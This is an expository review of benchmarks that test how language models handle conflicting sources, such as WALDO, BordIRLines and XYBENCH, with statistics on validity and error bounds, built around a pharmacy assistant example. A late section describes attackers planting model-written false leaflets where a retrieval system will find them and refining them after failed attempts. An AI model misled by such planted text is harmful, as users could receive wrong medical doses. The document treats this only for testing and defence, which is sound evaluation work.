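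Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, avoided translated source documents by starting from what Wikipedia's contributors had written in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali. They built their benchmark, WALDO, as follows:

1. Programs went through 1.9 million revisions to Wikipedia articles and dropped automatic edits, reversals, formatting changes and similar material.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, selected revisions that added a fact missing from the English article on the same subject.
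3. The same model wrote matching questions and answers about the fact in both languages.
4. It then inserted a false version of the fact into the English article.
5. GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model, answered each English question from the altered article. The researchers dropped the question if the answer wasn't the intended false one.

In one item, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll gives 3 March 2023 as the launch date of its YouTube channel, and the altered English article gives 7 April.

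About 4,800 revisions, or 0.25%, passed the first two steps and yielded 11,888 question-answer pairs. The researchers describe the result as a highly curated subset, not a representative sample of revisions. They also filtered the pairs separately for each tested model, keeping a pair only if the fact dated from after the model's training data ended and the model couldn't answer the question in either language without documents. On average, 23.8% of the pairs remained, ranging from 43% for GPT-4o to 8% for GPT-5.5. This filtering makes it unlikely that a stored answer influenced a model's choice between the articles, but it also means that the models answered different questions.

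Each model received both articles in random order and answered the same question once in English and once in the other language. Only the language of the question changed. On average, the eight models gave the account in the non-English article 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, showed the same pattern in the sources it cited. It cited the non-English article for 89.9% of the questions in that article's language, and the English article for 80.3% of the English questions. With the same two leaflets, the pharmacy's assistant might tell a customer who writes in French three grams and a customer who writes in English four grams.

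The models still followed the language of the question when the false version was in the non-English article instead. GPT-5.5 gave the original fact for 76.5% of the English questions and 20.4% of the questions in other languages. A preference for English text therefore doesn't explain why the models gave false answers. When both articles contained the same fact, the language of the question made little difference for most models, so it mattered mainly when the articles disagreed.

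#### Comparing the five languages

For three smaller open models, Ki and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the answer from the non-English article. They subtracted the probability when the question was in English from the probability when it was in the article's language. The table gives this difference for cases where the English article lacks the fact and for cases where it contains the false version.

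| Language | Wikipedia articles | Question-answer pairs | Difference, fact missing in English | Difference, false version in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2,325,608 | 957 | 8.4 points | 12.6 points |
| Chinese | 1,246,389 | 3,787 | 10.7 points | 17.8 points |
| Japanese | 1,133,444 | 3,074 | 14.1 points | 25.8 points |
| Korean | 437,373 | 1,937 | 15.2 points | 23.5 points |
| Bengali | 63,762 | 2,133 | 18.3 points | 28.0 points |

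The researchers conclude that the preference is stronger in languages with fewer resources. But they measured the probability of an answer in the article's language, and a model will rarely assign a high probability to a Bengali answer to an English question, whichever article it relies on. French answers are less affected because many names look the same in French and English. Subtracting the fourth column from the fifth gives a rough estimate of what the conflict adds: 4.2 points for French, 7.1 for Chinese, 8.3 for Korean, 9.7 for Bengali and 11.7 for Japanese. This puts Japanese first instead of Bengali. The simpler measure, how often a model gave the account in the non-English article, showed no clear pattern by resource level.

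Ki and colleagues also tested whether the preference was stronger for questions tied to the culture of the article's language, and found no significant difference. Even for Aya Expanse in Korean, where the preference was 29.6 points on culturally specific questions and 55.6 on general ones, the difference wasn't significant, so the groups must have been too small to rule out a sizeable effect.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the preference in the open models. In Llama 3.1, it fell from 63.0 points to between 1.5 and 2.3. The training rewarded models for answering English questions with the original fact. A model trained this way answers more consistently, but it may still not tell a user that accounts disagree, which the researchers say a system should do when nothing indicates which account is right.

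### Disagreements that already exist between languages

WALDO's missing facts occur naturally, but its conflicts are synthetic. Researchers have documented real inconsistencies between Wikipedia's language editions, such as in how they portray LGBT people, but according to Ki and colleagues, this work has generally not produced a reusable benchmark.

One difficulty is deciding whether two articles match. Ki and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Terra's judgement with INFOGAP, a method that breaks the articles into single facts and aligns them across languages. The two methods agreed on 97.1% of the cases without a match but on only 45.5% of the matches. In one example, the Korean article calls a BMW model a crossover SUV and the English article calls it an electric sport utility vehicle. INFOGAP counted this as a match, but GPT-5.6 Terra did not. The two descriptions are compatible, so neither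 method would be a reliable guide to conflicts without a human check.

#### Territorial disputes in 49 languages

Territorial disputes are easier to collect because governments state their claims publicly. BorderLines, by Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, covers 251 disputed territories from a list in the English Wikipedia. It has a multiple-choice question for each territory, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco. Each question appears in English and in the main language of every country that claims the territory, which makes 726 questions in 49 languages.

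The researchers used Google Translate to produce the questions instead of having them written natively in each language. They translated the sentence pattern and the place names separately, so that questions about different territories had the same wording apart from the names. They warn of grammatical errors in languages where words change form with their role in the sentence, and of names that the program copied from English.

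The models received no documents, so the test shows whether a model's own answers contradict each other. One measure is consistency, the share of language pairs in which the model names the same country. If it answers "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic, only one of three pairs agrees, and consistency is 33%. The other measure is geopolitical bias:

bias = (C − N) ÷ N

Here C is how often the model names the country in control when asked in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. For GPT-4, C was 76.9% and N was 63.2%, so the bias was (76.9 − 63.2) ÷ 63.2, or about 22%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are historical. The closest recent result is from WALDO, where the language of the question still determined which account GPT-5.5 gave, although that test supplied documents.

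Prompting GPT-4 to begin its answer with "As a UN peacekeeper" halved the bias to 10.2%, while "As a citizen of" and the claimant country's name raised it to 33.8%.

Inconsistent answers are not always errors. GPT-4 chose Russia when asked about Crimea in Russian, and added a note about international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and noted that the annexation was illegal. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, but most of the world considers it part of Ukraine, and the question doesn't specify whether control or recognition counts. A question that did specify, such as "Which country controls Crimea?", would have one answer in every language, and a model that gave two would be contradicting itself.

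#### Adding the articles

*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) adds documents to the test. Its dataset, BordIRLines, pairs 720 of these questions with passages from 905 Wikipedia articles. A search program selects ten passages for each question, either only in the question's language or in all the languages involved in the dispute.

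Consistency for three of the models, all from 2024, changed as follows:

| | No passages | Passages in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Command-R | 64.2% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9% | 77.2% |

Passages in a single language made both GPT models less consistent. Passages from all the relevant languages made the models more consistent, most of all Command-R, whose consistency rose to 78.7%. In this test, a model's answers depended less on the language of the question when it had both sides' articles. In WALDO, the models always had both articles, yet their answers still depended strongly on the language of the question. The tests are too different for a comparison to explain this, but one reason may be that WALDO's two articles always contradict each other on the exact point of the question.

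Many of the BordIRLines passages don't address the dispute, and GPT-4o judged only 21.5% of them relevant. People labelled 543 question-passage pairs in five languages, and GPT-4o labelled the full set in 49 languages. Its relevance labels matched the human ones fairly well, but its labels for which country a passage supported did not, and the researchers found this judgement subjective for people too. We therefore can't tell from the labels how many questions came with conflicting passages. The consistency scores don't depend on the labels, so they are still valid, but they measure how models handle search results about disputed places more than how they handle contradictions.

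A later study, *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025), reports that having GPT-4o reason through opposing arguments on the same type of question raised two measures of its consistency by 15% and 19.6% compared with ordinary retrieval.

### What native speakers found in generated questions

If natural conflicts are scarce in a language, a tester could have a model generate questions about its culture. In *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to list topics specific to each culture, extract facts about them, mainly from Wikipedia, and write 19,360 questions with answers in seven languages. The questions don't contain conflicts, but checks on them show how well a model can produce culturally specific material.

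Two native speakers per language reviewed a random sample of 120 questions with their answers. They rated 98.8% of the answers as high quality and 95.8% of the questions as clear. They also judged whether each question was culturally distinctive, meaning that its answer would differ between cultures or that it concerned something specific to one of them. Here the average was 83.9%, with large differences between languages:

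| Language | Culturally distinctive |
|---|---|
| Spanish | 95.0% |
| Chinese | 92.4% |
| Portuguese | 91.1% |
| Japanese | 89.0% |
| French | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 71.4% |
| Korean | 67.3% |

If the sample is representative, about 1,100 of the 3,346 Korean questions are not distinctively Korean. They may be clear, correct and fluent, but they test general knowledge in Korean. A reader who wanted to use only the Korean part could not see this from the overall average.

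Similar acceptance rates don't guarantee that two reviewers agreed on individual questions, though Zhang and colleagues treat them as evidence of consistency. The two Korean reviewers found 67.8% and 66.7% of the questions distinctive, so they could have agreed on anywhere from about 35% to 99% of the questions. A tester should publish the share of items on which the reviewers agreed in each language, along with Cohen's kappa.

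#### How an average can hide the better model

The model rankings in *CultureSynth* also changed with the language. A judge model compared each model's answers with those of Gemma 2 27B, and the score is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. These results for two models from 2024 are now outdated, but the pattern is instructive:

| Language | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
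| Spanish | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| French | 38.3 | 21.5 |
| Portuguese | 16.2 | 13.7 |
| Japanese | 11.1 | −6.0 |
| Chinese | −11.4 | 0.3 |
| Korean | −35.1 | −16.8 |
| Arabic | −37.4 | −5.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.6 | 6.3 |

GPT-4o mini has the higher average score, but Claude did better in four of the seven languages. Someone who used the average to choose a model for customers in France would pick the wrong one. Published results for any test in several languages should include each language's score and its margin of error.

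Margins of error can be wide even in a large benchmark. WALDO has 11,888 pairs, but only 968 remain for GPT-5.5 after the filter. If the filter keeps the same share of pairs in every language, about 78 of those are French, and a rate near 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

#### Languages that nobody checked

Datasets often list more languages than people have checked. BordIRLines covers 49 languages but has human labels in only five. CLEAR covers ten, all with the same subjects. WALDO always pairs English with another language, so it can't show what happens when a French article contradicts a Bengali one. A tester should list the languages in which native speakers reviewed the items, those in which only a program did, and those that the system's users speak but the test leaves out.

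Speakers of the same language can also live in countries with different rules. Bengali speakers in Dhaka and Kolkata have different medicine regulators, so a reviewer from one city might accept a leaflet that a reviewer from the other would reject. The pharmacy's tester needs reviewers who know the rules where the pharmacy's customers live.

### Where little text exists

Natural conflicts need at least two accounts of the same fact, so they become scarce faster than text does. Ten independent pages on a subject form 45 pairs that could disagree, five pages form 10, and two pages form only one:

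possible pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

The Bengali Wikipedia is about one ninetieth the size of the English one. Its articles are likely to cover fewer subjects in less detail, and an article translated from English repeats the English account instead of adding another. The collection methods described earlier also rely on work people have already done, such as tagging contradictions or checking claims, so a language with few editors and fact-checkers will have fewer known conflicts even where its sources disagree.

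Synthetic conflicts can fill part of this gap. WALDO has more than twice as many question-answer pairs in Bengali as in French, because its makers could alter an English article wherever a Bengali contributor had added a fact. These pairs are enough to test which of two documents a model follows, but they can't show what Bengali sources disagree about or how often, since a model chose what to change and made the changes in English.

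The risk of unnoticed errors is also greatest in these languages. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 59.9% of the names right in English but 42.2% in Bengali. A model with less knowledge of a subject is more likely to write an implausible falsehood, or to change a statement into something true when asked to falsify it. Automatic checks may not catch these errors, because the checking model may have the same gaps.

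Synthetic items can be native to a language and culture, however. A Bengali-speaking pharmacist could change the dose in a leaflet originally written in Bengali, and a colleague could confirm that the new dose is plausible but wrong for local patients. Neither version would need translating, and both would suit the pharmacist's customers. The edits could still leave artefacts, so these items need the same checks for them.

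A small set of natural conflicts is still necessary for comparison. Hou and colleagues' work on Wikipedia tags required half an hour per item. At that rate, 100 conflicts per language would take about 50 hours for one language and 500 for ten. Bengali would probably take longer, because people would first have to find contradictions that no editor had tagged.

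## Turning a score into a claim about reliability in use

Before the pharmacy lets its assistant answer customers, someone has to decide what the test results show about it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The guide summarises a framework from *Measurement to Meaning*, in which Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. For example, a high score on olympiad mathematics problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

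People make five kinds of claim from conflict benchmarks:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One checked case, with the input and the response saved | A case with a wrong label |
| This factor causes it | Items that differ only in that factor, or random assignment | Items that happened to have the factor, compared with others that didn't |
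| Model A is better than model B | The same items for both, with results for each kind of conflict and the shares of each kind in use | One average on one test |
| The system fails in x% of real cases | A random sample of real cases with checked labels | A set that someone built to contain conflicts |
| The system is safe against deliberate deception | Attacks by people who adapt to this system, with their effort stated | A fixed set of false texts |

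### One failure and its cause

A single case, whether natural, synthetic or adversarial, is enough to show that a failure can happen. If the assistant recommends four grams after reading two contradictory leaflets, it can make that mistake. The tester still has to check the label and repeat the question, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, gave several copies of each the same prompts. Responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash differed on whether they supported a false claim in 17% of comparisons on average, and those from the other three chatbots differed in 3 to 4%.

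Miao and colleagues conclude from their results on EnterpriseRAG that explicit instructions reliably improve how models handle conflicts, but they acknowledge that they didn't assign the instructions at random. The items with instructions may therefore have concerned different subjects or contained more obvious contradictions. Running every item once with the instruction and once without it would show whether the instruction causes the improvement.

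Real documents don't remove this problem. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied a situation close to the pharmacy's. They asked five models six questions about each of 1,476 medicines, including how to take it, and used official Australian consumer leaflets as the answer key. The models answered from abstracts of medical research published between 1975 and 2025. For each question, the researchers compared three selections of abstracts: those most similar to the question, those that contradicted the others most, and those that contradicted the others least. They report that contradictions made the answers less accurate.

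However, the three selections contain different abstracts, so they may differ in relevance, age or length as well. Length is a particular concern because longer abstracts have more chances of a high contradiction score. A program compared the sentences of two abstracts and kept the highest probability of contradiction for any pair. Removing only the contradictory sentence from an abstract would isolate the cause better, but the result would no longer be a real abstract.

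### When two models change places

A model's average score depends on the case mix, the share of each kind of conflict in the test or in use:

average score = (share of kind 1 × score on kind 1) + (share of kind 2 × score on kind 2) + …

Suppose model A scores 90% on substituted facts and 40% on clashes of opinion, while model B scores 70% on both:

| Case mix | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% substitutions, 20% opinions | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80% | 70% |
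| 20% substitutions, 80% opinions | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40 = 50% | 70% |

A leads by 10 points with the first mix and trails by 20 with the second, though neither model has changed. The two are level when substitutions make up 60% of the cases. A reader can work out the averages for any mix from the scores for each kind of case, but not from the overall result that A beat B by 80 to 70.

The formula assumes that the score on each kind of test item also holds for real cases of that kind. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a similar assumption for a university chatbot, though their study is about finding the right page rather than conflicts. They compared 1,851 questions that a Google program generated from the university's documents with 322 questions from 89 students. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions averaged 6.8, a typical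 one being "Session end date?"

The next table shows how often the right page was among the first five results. It includes only the 165 student questions for which the researchers could identify a right page.

| Search method | Generated questions | Student questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, by meaning | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
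| Qdrant, by meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The method with the clear lead on generated questions had no lead on the students' real questions, and it took eight times as long as the fastest method. The 1.8-point gap on the students' questions is a difference of three questions, which is too small to show that the order reversed. The students mostly asked about a few subjects, but this doesn't explain the whole drop in scores, because scores were also lower on their questions within six of the seven largest subjects that both sets covered. Reweighting the generated questions to match the students' mix of subjects would therefore still have given too high an estimate.

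#### A reversal with two possible explanations

*XYBENCH* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model notices that a question rests on a mistaken assumption. In one item, a user asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. The benchmark scores natural and synthetic items in the same way. Its items aren't conflicts between two sources, but the results show how hard it is to explain a change in ranking.

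The technical questions come mainly from Stack Overflow and related Stack Exchange sites, where people answer each other's questions. The researchers also collected 102 everyday questions from forums and their own experience. For the largest part, 6,272 questions, a Claude model invented users' mistakes from WikiHow's practical guides. The models identified the misconception this often:

| | Stack Overflow, natural | Stack Exchange, natural | Everyday, natural | WikiHow, synthetic |
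|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 46% | 52% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 63% | 45% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 53% | 47% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 55% | 50% | 45% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 59% | 52% | 61% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on the synthetic set and last on both technical sets, while GPT-5 came last on the synthetic set and first or joint first on the technical sets. These rankings may depend more on the subject of the questions than on whether they are synthetic, because on the natural everyday questions Claude was again joint first and GPT-5 joint last. The evidence for this is thin, since with 102 questions each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

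Another possible explanation is that models do better on questions written by a related model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the WikiHow questions and also judged the responses. Judges from OpenAI gave largely the same results, which makes a biased judge less likely but doesn't rule out an advantage from the questions. Having a second model write questions from the same guides would test this.

Giving two models the same test doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which is about attacks on AI systems, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Adversarial filtering, for example, can put one model at a disadvantage even when every model answers the same items.

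A difference between two scores can also be due to chance. Suppose model A answers 180 of 200 items correctly and model B answers 174. Only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. If A alone is right on 16 and B alone on 10, A's lead of 6 items has a standard error of about √(16 + 10) = 5.1 items, so it could easily be luck.

### How many warnings are right

The share of cases that contain a conflict, called the base rate, determines how far users can trust a warning. Suppose a detector reports 90% of conflicts (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 10% of the cases without one. Its precision is the share of its warnings that are right:

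precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

In 1,000 cases, this gives:

| Cases with a conflict | Correct warnings | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 50 | 450 ÷ 500 = 90% |
| 250 (25%) | 225 | 75 | 225 ÷ 300 = 75% |
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 45 ÷ 140 = 32% |

If only one question in a hundred involved a conflict, precision would be 9 ÷ 108, or about 8%, and the pharmacy's staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

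In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured the share of conflicts in a real collection. They drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia and used their search program, CLAIRE, to look for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, which is 3.3% of the sample (99% interval, 1.6% to 5.0%). Test sets usually contain far more conflicts than this. In the three used for *ConflictRAG*, the shares are 100%, 75% and about 68%.

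Only 52% of the facts CLAIRE flagged were inconsistent. If it had the same error rates on WIKICOLLIDE, the researchers' benchmark, where 34.7% of the facts are inconsistent, about nine in ten flags would be right. In practice, the error rates would also change, because the researchers filtered the benchmark to keep facts that something seemed to contradict, and such facts are harder to confirm as consistent than randomly chosen ones.

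A base rate also depends on the definition of a conflict. The 68% in *ConflictRAG* and the 4.0% from Semnani and colleagues both describe AmbigQA, a set of questions. The 68% is the share of questions for which a program detected conflicts, while the 4.0% is the share of answers that other text in Wikipedia contradicts. The shares in QACC and CONFLICTS also depended on the definition. The pharmacy needs to count conflicts in its own assistant's input, using the definition from its test.

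To claim that a system fails in x% of real cases, a tester needs a random sample of those cases. Few benchmarks have one. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, while 27.0% relied partly on whatever data was easy to obtain. Even a random sample of test items represents only the collection it was drawn from.

### No failures in 253 items

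A perfect score doesn't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent items all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

With 253 clean items, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 ÷ 253, or about 1.2%. If 10,000 customers a year asked questions that involved a conflict, up to about 120 of them could get a wrong answer. Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean items. A program can write 3,000 synthetic conflicts in a day, but collecting 3,000 natural ones would take 1,500 hours at half an hour each.

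The formula requires independent items. WikiContradict's 253 items come from only 130 tags. If items from the same tag always passed or failed together, the limit after a perfect score would be 2.3%. Repeated runs of the same prompt add even less independent evidence. The chatbot audit collected 416 responses from only 13 prompts. If none had supported a false claim, 3 ÷ 416 would suggest a limit of 0.7%. For new prompts of the same kind, the exact formula with n = 13 would give a limit closer to 21%.

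The limit also applies only to the population that the tester sampled. If all 253 items are leaflets with one swapped number, the 1.2% limit applies only to such leaflets. Suppose a tenth of the conflicts in use are clashes of opinion, which the test leaves out, and the assistant mishandles half of those. It then fails in at least 5% of real conflicts despite its perfect score, and adding more leaflets of the same kind to the test would not reveal this.

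Scoring errors and reused test items can also invalidate the limit. If the scoring program detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles. If developers correct the assistant until it passes all 253 items, the perfect score shows only that the corrections worked on those items, and a new estimate requires new items.

### When an opponent writes the false text

Synthetic items may be more realistic than naturally occurring ones for testing deliberate deception. Someone who wants the assistant to recommend four grams could have a language model write a convincing leaflet and publish it where the search program will find it. A tester who does the same produces nearly the same text. Generated falsehoods may differ in style from older human misinformation, but this matters less when the attacker also uses a language model. An outdated leaflet is a poor substitute for an attack because nobody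 wrote it to persuade.

The argument is sound for an opponent who writes one text and gives up if it fails. Real opponents can watch how the assistant responds, change the text and try again. Suppose 1.2% of false leaflets deceive the assistant, the most that 253 clean items would allow. If attempts are independent, an opponent who makes 100 of them succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.012)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

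An opponent who learns from each failure would need fewer attempts. The test leaflets stay the same while the attacks improve, so the score on them becomes less informative over time. The tester also chose the subjects of the leaflets, whereas an opponent can look for the medicine the assistant has the least reliable information about.

The chatbot audit suggests that the choice of subject affects the result. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated claims from a network of Kremlin-linked websites in 33% of answers. The later audit found support for false claims in only 5% of responses. It used some different prompts, and the auditors criticise NewsGuard for mixing responses that repeated a claim with responses that flagged it as disinformation. Nearly all of the 34 responses that cited the network answered narrow questions on which reputable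 sources had published little. The chatbots tested are now out of date, and neither 33% nor 5% is an estimate of how often ordinary users receive false claims, because both studies chose prompts about known disinformation.

A test that places the false leaflet directly in the input skips part of the attack, since an opponent would first have to get the search program to fetch it. To test the whole system, the pharmacy could have people attack the live assistant and let them adjust their texts as they go. The result would support a claim such as "five testers with two days each didn't get the assistant to give a wrong dose". This claim is much narrower than "safe against deception", but another team can repeat the attack after each update and compare the results.

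### Combining synthetic and natural material

A study can combine a large synthetic set, which provides enough items to compare many kinds of conflict, with a smaller natural set, which shows whether the main results carry over. Synthetic items cost little to write. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a different dataset from Miao and colleagues' EnterpriseRAG, contains 511,962 generated company documents. They are generated because no company could release a real collection of that size without breaching confidentiality. Its makers acknowledge that the documents fit together less well than real ones and contain less realistic clutter.

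The natural set costs the most to build, and its main weakness is its small size. With 100 natural items and a score of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points, which is too large to detect a modest difference. The margin is even larger with the 27 natural conflicts in EnterpriseRAG. The two sets should also cover the same subjects, or the tester will face the same puzzle as with XYBENCH's technical and everyday questions.

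**Controlled edits to real documents** keep the length, layout and digressions of real text while letting the tester control the contradiction. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, AllSpark Team (2026) used such edits to make training data, but the procedure could also produce a test. A language model changed names and numbers in 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and technical standards, and wrote questions about them. Another model answered each question with and without the edited document. The team kept a question only if the answer given with the document met at least 60% of the criteria, the answer given without it met at most 30%, and the gap between them was at least 40 percentage points.

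The drawbacks are these repeated runs and the rejected material, since 32.5% of the questions failed the check at first. The team also acknowledges that its rewriting isn't perfect, and an incomplete edit that leaves the old number in one place makes the document contradict itself. Anyone testing context-memory conflicts would need another check, because a low score without the edited document could mean that the model remembers the original fact, which creates a conflict, or that it knows nothing about the subject, which doesn't. Scoring the same answer against the original document would distinguish the two.

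Only usage logs, or something close to them, show what people ask and what the search program fetches in response. But logs raise privacy problems. Miao and colleagues started from company logs that they can't release, so outsiders can't check how well the finished items represent the logs. Labelling logs also takes a lot of work. If one question in a hundred involves a conflict, finding 100 conflicts means reading about 10,000 records.

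A detector can reduce how much people have to read. Semnani and colleagues had people check only the 44 facts that CLAIRE had flagged out of 700, so they describe their figure as a lower bound. Checking a random sample of the other 656 would help estimate how many contradictions CLAIRE missed. If people checked 100 of them and found one contradiction, that would suggest about seven among the 656, though with a wide margin of error.

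A less obvious weakness of logs is that many real questions are hard to score. Kucia and Gawlik had no logs because their chatbot was not yet in use, so they asked students for questions they had recently needed answered. For 157 of the 322 questions (49%), the researchers could not identify a single page with the answer, often because the question needed live or personal information. The best method found the right page for about 90 of the other 165, so its success rate over all 322 could be anywhere from 28%, if it mishandled every unscored question, to 77%, if it handled them all well.

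### Whether stated limits restrain the claims

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations on evaluation from 52 studies and found agreement that reporting is weak. Most readers see only a paper's abstract, so a limitation stated in an appendix does little to qualify the claim.

XYBENCH has a full page of limitations. Yerukola and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic questions may differ from natural ones, that all the questions are in English, and that they have no human answers for the WikiHow part. The abstract omits these limitations and the fact that 77% of the questions are synthetic. It reports that models identify at most 63% of misconceptions, compared with 79 to 90% for humans. The 63% leaves out Claude's 68% on the WikiHow questions. This is reasonable, since there are no human answers to compare it with, but the abstract doesn't explain the omission.

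The way the technical questions were chosen makes a high human score likely, and the stated limitations don't include this. The researchers chose questions where someone in the answers or comments had mentioned an "XY problem", the sites' term for this kind of misconception, so at least one person had already noticed it. A fairer comparison would give the questions to people who hadn't seen the original discussion.

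In their abstract, Miao and colleagues present EnterpriseRAG as "directly informing deployment decisions". The only hint there that most of its conflicts are synthetic is the word "simulates". Their limitations section covers the restriction to text, the automatic judge and the strict scoring, but not the fact that 282 of the 309 conflicts are synthetic. The caution about the 27 natural ones is in an appendix.

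Other abstracts are more careful. Kucia and Gawlik say that they studied the information system of one university faculty, give the size of both sets and limit their explanation to "our setting", but they omit that they could score only about half of the students' questions. Semnani and colleagues write that at least 3.3% of Wikipedia's facts contradict another fact. As they note, the program may have missed some, but their interval starts at 1.6%, so "at least 1.6%" would be safer.

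These papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such gaps are. The abstracts in this group tend to include sample sizes and settings but leave out where the conflicts came from, which they could state in a short phrase such as "most items are synthetic."

### What the pharmacy should disclose

Bean and colleagues recommend publishing a completed checklist with a reason for every skipped item. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) divides the work: the provider of a system supplies evidence of what it can do, and the organisation that uses it justifies why that evidence applies locally. It also warns against averages that hide a serious weakness. With invented figures, the pharmacy's disclosure could look like this:

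1. Claim: when the files contain an outdated leaflet and a current one, the assistant usually gives the current limit and mentions the difference. The claim doesn't cover photographs, disputed research or planted text.
2. Items: a tester edited 200 leaflets, and two pharmacists found 60 pairs of outdated and current leaflets in the files. Nobody selected items by the assistant's answers.
3. Scoring: a correct response gives the current limit and mentions that another leaflet differs. Two pharmacists scored 100 responses separately and agreed on 96.
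4. Results: the assistant handled 180 of the 200 edited leaflets correctly (90%, plus or minus 4 points) and 45 of the 60 natural pairs (75%, plus or minus 11). An appendix gives the results for each language.
5. False alarms: the assistant reported a difference in 6 of 200 matched sets of leaflets that agreed (3%).
6. Use: in a random sample of 2,000 customer questions, 20 brought up contradictory leaflets, nearly all of them outdated. The 75% is therefore the more relevant score, and customers would see about four false warnings for every correct one.
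7. Validity: the results apply to the model, search program and files of 1 October 2026. The pharmacy has kept 50 unused leaflets for a new test after the next update.
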